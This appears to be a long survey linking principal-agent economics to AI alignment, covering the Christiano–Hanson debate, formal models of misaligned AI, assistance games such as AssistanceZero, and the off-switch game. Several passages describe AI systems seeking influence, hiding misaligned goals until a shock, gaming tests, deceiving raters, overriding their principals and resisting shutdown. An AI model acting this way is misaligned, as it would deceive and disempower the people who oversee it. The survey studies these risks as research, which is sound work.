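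It is unclear how much of this came from contract theory. The researchers call their model "conceptually related to contract design" but state that they do not explicitly use tools from that literature. An appendix sets out the correspondence and describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as "mostly a conceptual framework". The follower's best response comes from a formula that the decoding procedure approximates, so the researchers did not have to test whether the language model responds to incentives. One could state the optimization problem and prove the theorem without knowing about principals and agents. The leader's point of view did contribute one idea, that a reward is an instrument and need not faithfully copy what the user wants. In the example with the slanted answer, that idea accounts for the whole difference between 1.23 and 1.69.

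## The principal-agent literature as evidence about AI risk

Economists have long studied how much principals lose when they delegate to people with interests of their own. If AI systems are agents in the same sense, that research might help forecast what people could lose by relying on them. In 2019 and 2020 a small group of researchers debated whether it does, mostly in blog posts and comments.

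### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's answer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano started the argument with *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes how people could lose control of the future without a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. The first half is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error is good at finding ways to persuade someone but much worse at helping them work out what is true. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to follow, and the fixes would depend on automated trial and error.

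The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through many policies and keeps those that score well, and an influence-seeking policy would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. He worried that many different goals lead to seeking influence, but took some comfort from the fact that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goal before they could fake having it. If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well until some shock, such as a war or serious cyberattack, set off more failures than people could recover from.

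Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He took Christiano to be claiming that more capable AI systems would extract so much more from people, and fail them so much more badly, that people would end up worse off. Hanson distinguishes agency rents, the extra that an agent earns, from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what it wants whether or not the agent earns more. He finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the activity. In that case, if AI doubled the value people get, it would also double their losses, and they would still be better off.

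Hanson lists conditions that economists have found to make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate, but smarter agents are not among them. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet their models typically produce modest rents. Hanson doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with abler advisers.

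### What changes when the agent is abler

The answer depends on what the agent becomes more capable of doing. Consider again the contractor who succeeds with probability 0.8 by working hard, at a cost of 2, and with probability 0.4 by taking it easy. Success is worth 12 to the company, which pays 5 for it. The contractor could come to find hard work less tiring, so that its cost falls from 2 to 1, or could learn a free trick that makes the work look successful with probability 0.9 and does 100 of damage to the company.

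| Contractor | Pay on success | Contractor's expected gain | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Finds hard work easier | 2.5 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Learns the trick, and the company knows | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Learns the trick, and the company does not know | 5 | 4.5 | −104.5 |

The second row supports Hanson, since the company gains and the rent falls. In the third row the company can no longer use a bonus, because any bonus would reward the trick, but it loses only 0.8 because it knows what the contractor can do. As one commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out, a rational principal never does worse by delegating than by keeping control, because it could always decline to delegate. The disaster in the last row can happen only if the principal has overlooked something, which standard models rule out by assumption.

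In his comments there, Christiano argued that economists would normally model greater intelligence as having more information, and that their models make the principal infinitely smart too. He expected a limited principal to face costs like those of hidden information. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter people do not seem to make worse agents. He also said that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents already existed and did not show huge rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson gave search links and three papers. The reader replied that in all three, either only the agent was limited or both parties were equally limited. Hanson's claim therefore lacks its strongest evidence. The table suggests that Christiano's comparison with hidden information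 does not by itself imply a catastrophe, since a principal that merely lacks information can allow for that.

Christiano also thought that the child king would suffer when a neighbouring king got smarter advisers, because competition would force the child to defer more and more to his own advisers. Hanson asked for a model in which both rivals end up worse off. Such a model would not be hard to write, since an arms race has this structure. But the loss would come from rivalry between the principals, so research on a single principal and its agent would not measure it.

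### What an agent does with its rents

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the economics with help from several contract theorists. They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high rents, and he said it did not. He compared the scenario to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms but could leave them worse off if it led to conflict. He thought that even without conflict, people would lose their share of influence over the future, which they care about.

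On this reading, AI systems earn ordinary rents, save them and eventually have more influence than people do. Principal-agent models can estimate the rents but don't cover what agents do with them. As Carlier and Davidson put it, a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer has done terrible harm, but the harm is not an agency rent.

Suppose that people own 100 and AI systems have saved 1. People's wealth grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10% because they reinvest everything. After about 70 years, each side owns about 790. People are nearly eight times richer than at the start, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen from 99% to half. Had the AI systems started with 0.5, they would have caught up only about a decade later. Carlier and Davidson call the level of rents a crucial consideration, but in this example the difference in growth rates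 matters much more, provided that rents are not zero.

The example also assumes that AI systems can own and keep property. Hanson compared them to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence went mostly to their owners. Carlier and Davidson note that a system switched off after each task would have trouble saving anything. Whether AI systems can accumulate wealth therefore depends on the law and on how people deploy them, both of which contract theory takes as given.

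Christiano's clarification baffled Hanson. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said he had thought agency failure was the whole point. If the worry was only about redistributing wealth, he did not see why AI should be worse than any other large social change. His reading was reasonable, since manipulated customers and false crime figures are agency failures, and Christiano had compared the early stages to principal-agent problems in human institutions. The clarification makes the scenario consistent with modest rents but also less novel, because Hanson had already granted that AI systems might become richer and more influential than people.

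### Whether competition would remove the rents

Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents will get some rents whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai objected in the comments that agents competing for work should bid against one another until no rent is left, so an apparent agency rent might result from too little competition. He pointed to a model from a lecture in which effort is hidden but the agent gets no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could", but Dai still wanted to see a model that clearly produced a rent without some other advantage for the agent.

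In the contractor example, competition alone does not remove the rent. Suppose a hundred identical contractors want the project, and one offers to work for 3 on success. Once hired, that contractor would expect 0.4 from hard work and 1.2 from easy work, and so would choose easy work. The company therefore keeps paying 5 on success, and the winner still gets a rent of 2. The rent exists because effort is hidden and the agent has nothing to forfeit. Competition removes it only if contractors can pay for the job in advance, in which case they bid up to 2, or if the company can fine them. Dai was right about models that allow such payments.

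The effects of competition are harder to predict for AI systems. Carlier and Davidson suggest that AI agents might compete more than human workers do, because copying a system is easy. They quote an economics paper in which a principal auctions the job and picks the agent with the smallest incentive problem. But copies of one system all have the same incentive problem, so an auction among them achieves little. Copies may also find it easier to coordinate, which Hanson himself lists as making delegation harder. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and they leave open which effect would be larger.

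### Actions the principal never thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one system quickly becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a simple goal with disastrous results. They say its central feature is unawareness, the case in the last row of the table, because the designers never think of the catastrophic action. They also say the scenario involves very high agency rents, but the contractor who does 100 of damage gains only 4.5. An agent can ruin its principal while gaining very little, so the principal's loss is a better measure of the danger than the agent's rent.

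The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write down a model in which the principal has missed something the agent could do. For example, a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide levels, and knows of only one way to achieve them, might end up rewarding a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett suggested that economists give such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly, and warned against taking this neglect as evidence that it cannot happen. Carlier and Davidson concluded that extending the models in this direction would teach little, because the only uncertainty is whether the principal has missed something, and the modeller has to assume the answer.

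Hanson disagreed in the comments, arguing that principals often fail to anticipate things in ordinary delegation, so if models without unawareness explained it badly, economists would have reason to build better ones. He also argued that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. He denied having claimed strong evidence against high rents, and said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied.

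This demand is fair when the studied cases resemble the new one. Hanson cited 234,000 papers containing the phrase "principal-agent", but Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One commenter noted that they had not described their search method, which matters for a negative result. Still, if they are even roughly right, hardly anyone has studied whether smarter agents are worse, so the lack of such findings is weak evidence that they are not.

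Carlier and Davidson add that results about one kind of delegation often fail for another, since the best contract depends on details such as how effort affects outcomes. This counts as much against using the models to predict a catastrophe as against using them to rule one out. Carlier and Davidson may also be too pessimistic about models of unawareness, since at least one such model has a result that does not follow immediately from its assumptions. Carroll showed in 2015 that a fixed share of the proceeds is the safest contract when the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions. But his model assumes that an unlisted action can do no worse than produce nothing and that the principal sees what it produces, so his result gives no protection against an action that does harm or hides its effects.

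### Who enforces the contract

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, responded to the example of the child king in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) by listing rulers whose advisers had turned on them. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England and probably had him killed. King Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents in economic models behave tolerably because strong institutions punish them, and that powerful AI systems might escape punishment.

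A commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked his cases. If advisers depose child rulers no more often than adult ones, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser does not seem to matter. The objection weakens the list as evidence about intelligence, but not Armstrong's point about institutions, which concerns what agents can get away with at any level of ability.

Carlier and Davidson agreed that most of this literature assumes enforceable contracts, and that the assumption would be implausible if AI became very powerful very quickly. Otherwise, they argued, people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon realise it and stop using them. This seems too optimistic. As one reader replied, people might keep using such systems because the benefits exceeded the losses they could see, and a deceptive system might give no warning. Some economic work covers contracts that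 need no enforcer because both sides want to keep dealing, but an AI system that could defy the police would probably have little to gain from further cooperation with people.

Another commenter thought Armstrong was wrong to treat the contract as a legal document, because people will mostly delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motivations. A system tends to preserve its own motivation, so a contract in this sense enforces itself. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the two senses of "contract" differ, and said that an economist would put the motivation in the agent's utility function and treat enforcement as a background assumption.

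The reply succeeds against Armstrong's literal wording, but it does not remove the risk. If the designers got the motivation wrong, a system that preserves it is harder to correct. The reply also assumes that people can set a system's motivation directly, whereas training only influences it.

### Models since 2020

Economists have since built formal models of misaligned AI, but in the best-known ones the agent does not reason better than its principal. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-maximizing firms that use AI to help produce and promote more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace those that serve the firm. Ely and Szentes state in the abstract of an earlier version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted in 2023, that unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive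 equilibrium reduces consumption to "catastrophic levels".

This is a formal model of something close to the second half of Christiano's scenario. In it, competition, which Dai expected to remove rents, can also spread the wrong machines. The danger comes from selection and opacity, so it exists even when the agent isn't clever. Perfect transparency is hard to achieve, and given how sensitive such models are, it matters a great deal whether partial transparency would reduce the harm.

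Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, comes closer to Hanson's question of whether losses stay modest. A firm's owner knows what its AI agent wants but cannot control how the agent uses its computing capacity, A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the work, and chooses b to maximize

m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f(b) is the score from the unauthorised task, and m is the share of profit that survives, on average, a possible economy-wide loss. The more capacity all agents divert, the likelier that loss becomes. If its probability is 0.2 and it destroys half of output, m is 0.9. Useful work is then worth 10% less to the agent, while the unauthorised score keeps its full value.

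Price changes have the opposite effect. When agents divert capacity, demand for workers falls, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable, so agents have a reason to return to useful work. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy may have one equilibrium or several, some with little diversion and some with a lot. If every firm checks more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit of the extra checking.

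Pinter's model therefore allows for both Hanson's modest losses and something worse. To choose between them, he asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with little diversion. This is weak evidence, and he acknowledges that measuring AI preferences would need careful econometric work. The model also does not settle the dispute about intelligence, because the agent's advantage is control over resources and the owner correctly anticipates what it will do. Pinter mentions other recent work, including a model of reward design when the agent's preferences and capabilities are unknown, but formal models of a principal that reasons less well than its agent still seem to be rare.

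There is a little direct evidence on whether more capable systems make worse agents. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task where the principal's aims conflicted with the model's dispositions, and both models overrode the principal. The older GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Hanson's rule of thumb and Christiano's both predict that a more capable agent would make at least as much use of an information advantage. But comparing two models on one task cannot separate the effect of capability from differences in how OpenAI trained them.

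## Assistance games: an agent that does not know its user's goal

In principal-agent models, the agent has its own interests and the principal tries to limit the damage. In an assistance game, the agent wants whatever its user wants, but it does not know what that is and has to find out from what the user does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a system's values with people's.

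### The game

A human and an assistant act in the same world. The game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after the two players act
- one set of actions for the human and another for the assistant
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, in which θ stands for what this particular human wants
- a reward function R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the state, h the human's action and a the assistant's action
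- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks θ at the start, and only the human sees it. At each step both players observe the state, act and see what the other did. The human's policy π_H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy π_A can depend only on the states and actions so far. It cannot depend on the rewards, which would give θ away. Together the two policies earn a joint return,

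J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ],

which is their total discounted reward, averaged over θ and chance. An optimal pair of policies makes J as large as possible.

Because both players receive the same reward, most of contract theory does not apply. The assistant needs no bonus and earns no agency rent, but it may still misunderstand what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this information gap is the only source of AI misalignment, since designers who could write down the right reward function could program it in. Their argument again assumes that a trained system pursues the objective it is given.

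In an assistance game, the principal has the private information and wants the agent to learn it, whereas in adverse selection the agent knows its own type and may gain by hiding it.

### Why it pays to teach

In an example from "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

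Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. An assistant that expects people to act as if alone would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| Person makes | Worth | Assistant then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

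By giving up 0.02, the person gets 4.1 more from the assistant. In the optimal solution, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55) makes one of each, whereas people working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The person needs no separate reward for teaching, because teaching increases the reward they share with the assistant. Averaged over all values of θ, the total in this example rises only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

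Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task in which a human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to continue alone from a random position. The human either went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, as an expert would, or visited other valuable spots too, to teach the robot. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed that the human was somewhat unreliable, because if the human is assumed to behave perfectly, many different reward functions are consistent with the same path.

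### The assistant's problem

If the human's policy is fixed, the human becomes part of the assistant's environment. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP, which is a decision problem in which the actor cannot see the whole state and has to act on evidence about it. Here the hidden part of the state is θ, and the evidence is what the human does. After seeing the human take action h in state s, the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

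new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(h | s, θ).

An assistant that maximizes the joint return will sometimes ask questions. Suppose it thinks its user wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.1. Guessing coffee yields 0.6 on average and asking yields 0.9, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure of coffee, it would do better to guess. The argument that an assistant would let its user switch it off also relies on the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants.

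Finding the best pair of policies is harder than finding the assistant's best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator tells both players what to do. At every step, the coordinator has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for each possible θ. With three human actions and 10 possible goals, there are 59,049 such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. It could solve larger problems, and teaching still appeared in the solutions.

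In practice, there is no coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow an agreed plan is infeasible, and they leave open how a person and an assistant would reach compatible policies on their own.

### Where the idea came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already described a very similar problem in 2007, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They wanted to build software that could organize office work or help people with dementia, and they modelled the assistant's task as a POMDP whose hidden state was the user's goal. In a longer 2014 version, Fern and colleagues called these problems hidden-goal MDPs. They proved that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete, and so intractable in general, even when actions have no random effects.

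Earlier models treated the user as part of the environment and took the user's behavior as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a player who chooses a policy. Without this change, the user has no incentive to teach the agent.

Their other starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Stuart Russell proposed in 1998 for working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. A system that adopted the reward function it inferred would go wrong. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to get coffee for itself, when its designers meant it to bring coffee to those people. The technique also assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for people explaining or demonstrating what they want.

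"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" discusses principal-agent models in two paragraphs, but its theorems use none of their results. Its reduction to a POMDP comes from work on decentralized control. Team theory, which studies people who share a goal but know different things, may be the area of economics that fits best. It goes back to work by Roy Radner and others around 1960. Game theory did contribute the idea of asking what the human's best response would be. The paper also suggests an extension "akin to mechanism design", in which an assistant serves several people with competing objectives. That is closer to the usual problem in economics, because those people might have reason to mislead the assistant.

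### AssistanceZero

Early work solved only small assistance games, typically with about 10 possible goals on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the human sees the plan of the house, and there are about 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for an action that brings the building one step closer to the plan and lose 1 point for an action that takes it one step further away.

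The assistant can help early on, for example by digging a foundation once the human has marked its outline, but it needs to know much more before it can add decorations.

#### Why standard training failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a simulated human to imitate recorded players and kept its policy fixed. Working alone, it finished 70.8% of the house with 200 placing and breaking actions. They then trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With that assistant, the simulated human finished 71.6% with 203 actions, and the assistant contributed nothing.

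The rewards partly explain the failure. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If it is 30% sure, it loses 0.4 on average. An untrained assistant is rarely more than half sure of anything, so it learns to stop building before it has learned to guess the plan. The shared reward is also a noisy signal because it depends on the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls.

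The best of many variants, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded this way might gain by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

#### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favours the ones that turn out well. The search requires the next state and reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network with four outputs, or heads, two of which predict the missing information.

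| Head | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action to take | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value | Total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Reward parameters | Which block belongs in each cell | The real plan |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the human did |

During the search, the program simulates an assistant action, draws a likely human reply from the human-action head, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans. The reward counts each cell separately, so the program needs only probabilities for each cell and doesn't have to list 10^400 houses. The training program can use the real plan because it chose that plan.

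With the same simulated human, the new assistant built 27% of the house. Together they finished 79.8% of it, and the human took 158 actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the improvement did not come from extra computation during play. An assistant without memory built nothing useful, which makes sense because the task consists of gathering evidence.

#### Choosing the human model

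Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. They trained two to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned by imitation from up to 18 recorded sessions by five people, and half of the sessions included an expert player as assistant. The other three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what an imitation model would do. The table shows one or two models of each type. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the actions of real players building alone.

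| Simulated human | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximizing, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximizers were much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitation model predicted people best, but its small mistakes added up and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model, which came close on both measures. They also tested each assistant with the simulated humans it had not trained with, and the assistants trained with reward maximizers did worst.

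#### Results

The main comparison included two rival assistants. One, like code-completion software, learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a human's next action, and acted when it was confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the expert assistant in the recorded sessions, much as developers train language models on example answers before using human feedback. The piKL human then built 1,000 houses in each condition.

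| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant inferred the mistake and removed the others.

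This is good evidence that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help real people, but weaker evidence that the approach is better than current training methods. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert play, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they hope assistance games will replace. They explain that people usually compare single responses in this method, and that most of the assistant's actions are movements, so a rater would have to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. They mainly object that human feedback can reward a system for fooling its raters. The Minecraft experiment has no raters, so it does not test whether assistance games solve that problem.

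### Learning together

In AssistanceZero, the assistant practises with a simulated human whose goals the training program knows. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who learn to work together as they go. In each of T rounds, the human sees their preference for that round and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the shared reward, which is between 0 and 1. The measure of failure is the α-assistance regret,

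α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned),

where the best pair is chosen with hindsight.

The researchers give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret grows more slowly than T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.9 a round, the players will eventually average at least about 0.57. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

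The difficulty is the number of possible policy pairs, which is 10^20 with 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player. The assistant's policy can be seen as a menu that pairs each human action with a fixed response, from which the human picks whichever combination suits the current preference. An extra item helps less when the menu is already long. This property is called submodularity, and the proof relies on known methods for maximizing submodular functions.

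The guarantee may become useful only after many rounds. The basic bound on regret over T rounds grows with T^(3/4) and with the number of actions. If the human and the assistant have 10 actions each, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.1 only after about a trillion rounds. If they start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the bound grows with T^(1/2), and the average falls to 0.1 after about four million rounds. The algorithms may do much better than these bounds.

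The human also has to follow an algorithm that changes its policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The preferences may change from round to round but cannot depend on what happened earlier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when they do depend on it. The guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that influences what its users want.

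### Learning the goal from one action

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when an assistant can learn the goal from a single human action. In their example, a person and an assistant have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The goal is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1. Suppose the assistant initially gives A a probability of 0.2.

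Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants A would then place a block at the side, while someone who wants B would be equally likely to place it at the side or on top. When the assistant sees a block at the side, the probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × ½), or one third. B is still more likely, so the assistant puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top, the assistant rules out A and again completes B. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit on what the assistant can learn an "inference ceiling". In the example, it applies whenever the starting probability of A is below one third.

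They propose a "pragmatic" assistant, which assumes that people choose their actions with the assistant's reaction in mind. It models a person interacting with the ordinary assistant above, except that the ordinary assistant now sometimes makes mistakes. If the ordinary assistant picks each move with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected score, the person can expect the following scores.

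| Person wants | Places block at side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B does better by placing a block on top, because the ordinary assistant then knows the goal for certain. So the pragmatic assistant takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, and completes the right shape each time. The person loses nothing by signalling, since both placements are correct for B.

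Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies when every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling loses no reward. Computing the pair is about as easy as it would be if the assistant knew the goal. Few games meet these conditions. A game with more goals than human actions cannot, which excludes the Minecraft game, with over 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals. The paperclip game is also excluded, because teaching in it loses a little reward.

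### When the human model is wrong

What the assistant learns depends on its model of how people behave. Earlier alignment researchers objected that pragmatic assistants are especially sensitive to this model, because they may see hints that the person didn't intend. Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, whether or not the model is accurate, and so give people more control.

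We can check both claims with their example. Suppose 20% of people want A and 80% want B, as the assistant expects. The average scores are as follows.

| Assistant | People act as if alone | People signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with people who do not signal, because half of those who want B place a block at the side and get A. Lazarski and Fisac are right that the assistant gives people more control, since anyone who knows how it works can get the shape they want. But new users have not learned this yet, so the objection still applies to them.

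The other reply is to learn the human model from data. In AssistanceZero, a model built from the recorded play of five people produced an assistant that helped 16 others. This result is encouraging, but the players all had a complete plan in front of them. A model of people who are still deciding what they want would be harder to build.

### Goals outside the set

The assistant also needs a list of possible goals. If it gives a goal zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the person does. As a partial safeguard, the assistant can stop when the person's actions don't fit any goal on its list. Lazarski and Fisac say that a robot would typically do this, but it works only if the unlisted goal leads to actions that don't fit the listed ones.

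Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace the fixed list of possible goals with one that changes during a conversation. A shopper might ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and later add that it must be dairy-free. In their system, called GOOD, a language model proposes goals in plain words, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. Another step then determines whether the system acts or keeps talking.

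In a small test on 30 multiple-choice questions, when the right answer was certain to be among the 20 candidates, ranking them by pairwise comparison found it every time. Asking a model for the most likely candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the candidates had to be generated from the question, pairwise comparison succeeded 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. This suggests that the objection about the set of goals is serious and that better inference does not remove it.

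Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. At least one version matched or beat systems that kept only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and judged most of the results. The researchers do not claim that the method is optimal or converges, so it uses the idea of tracking uncertainty about goals without the theorems.

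### Language models

GOOD prompts existing language models rather than training them. No published work appears to have trained a language model by solving an assistance game. Ma and colleagues write that nobody had yet applied these games to modern language-model agents, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe doing so as future work.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a chat assistant might be trained in an assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to a simulated user but not to the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it would have many messages in which to work out the task and complete it. It would gain less by deceiving the user, because the judge would know the real task.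 For coding, θ could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user missed.

The plan might well reduce deception of users, but an assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it could with any learned reward. The simulated user would also have to resemble real users.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the parts that a language model can predict, such as boilerplate, and to leave the important design decisions to the person. The method does not try to infer the user's goal, so it needs no list of goals, but it still depends on a model of what people are likely to write.

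## The off-switch game and the conditions of its result

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to ask. "The Off-Switch Game", from the group that proposed assistance games, applies the same reasoning to whether a machine would let a person switch it off. Almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to stay on, since a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is off.

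Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question to one robot, one human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it moves first. It can:

- act at once, which yields U and leaves the human no say
- switch itself off, which yields 0
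- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

### Why waiting pays

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Since waiting is at least as good as each of them for every value of U, it is also at least as good on average:

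E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. Its advantage over the best alternative is

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately.

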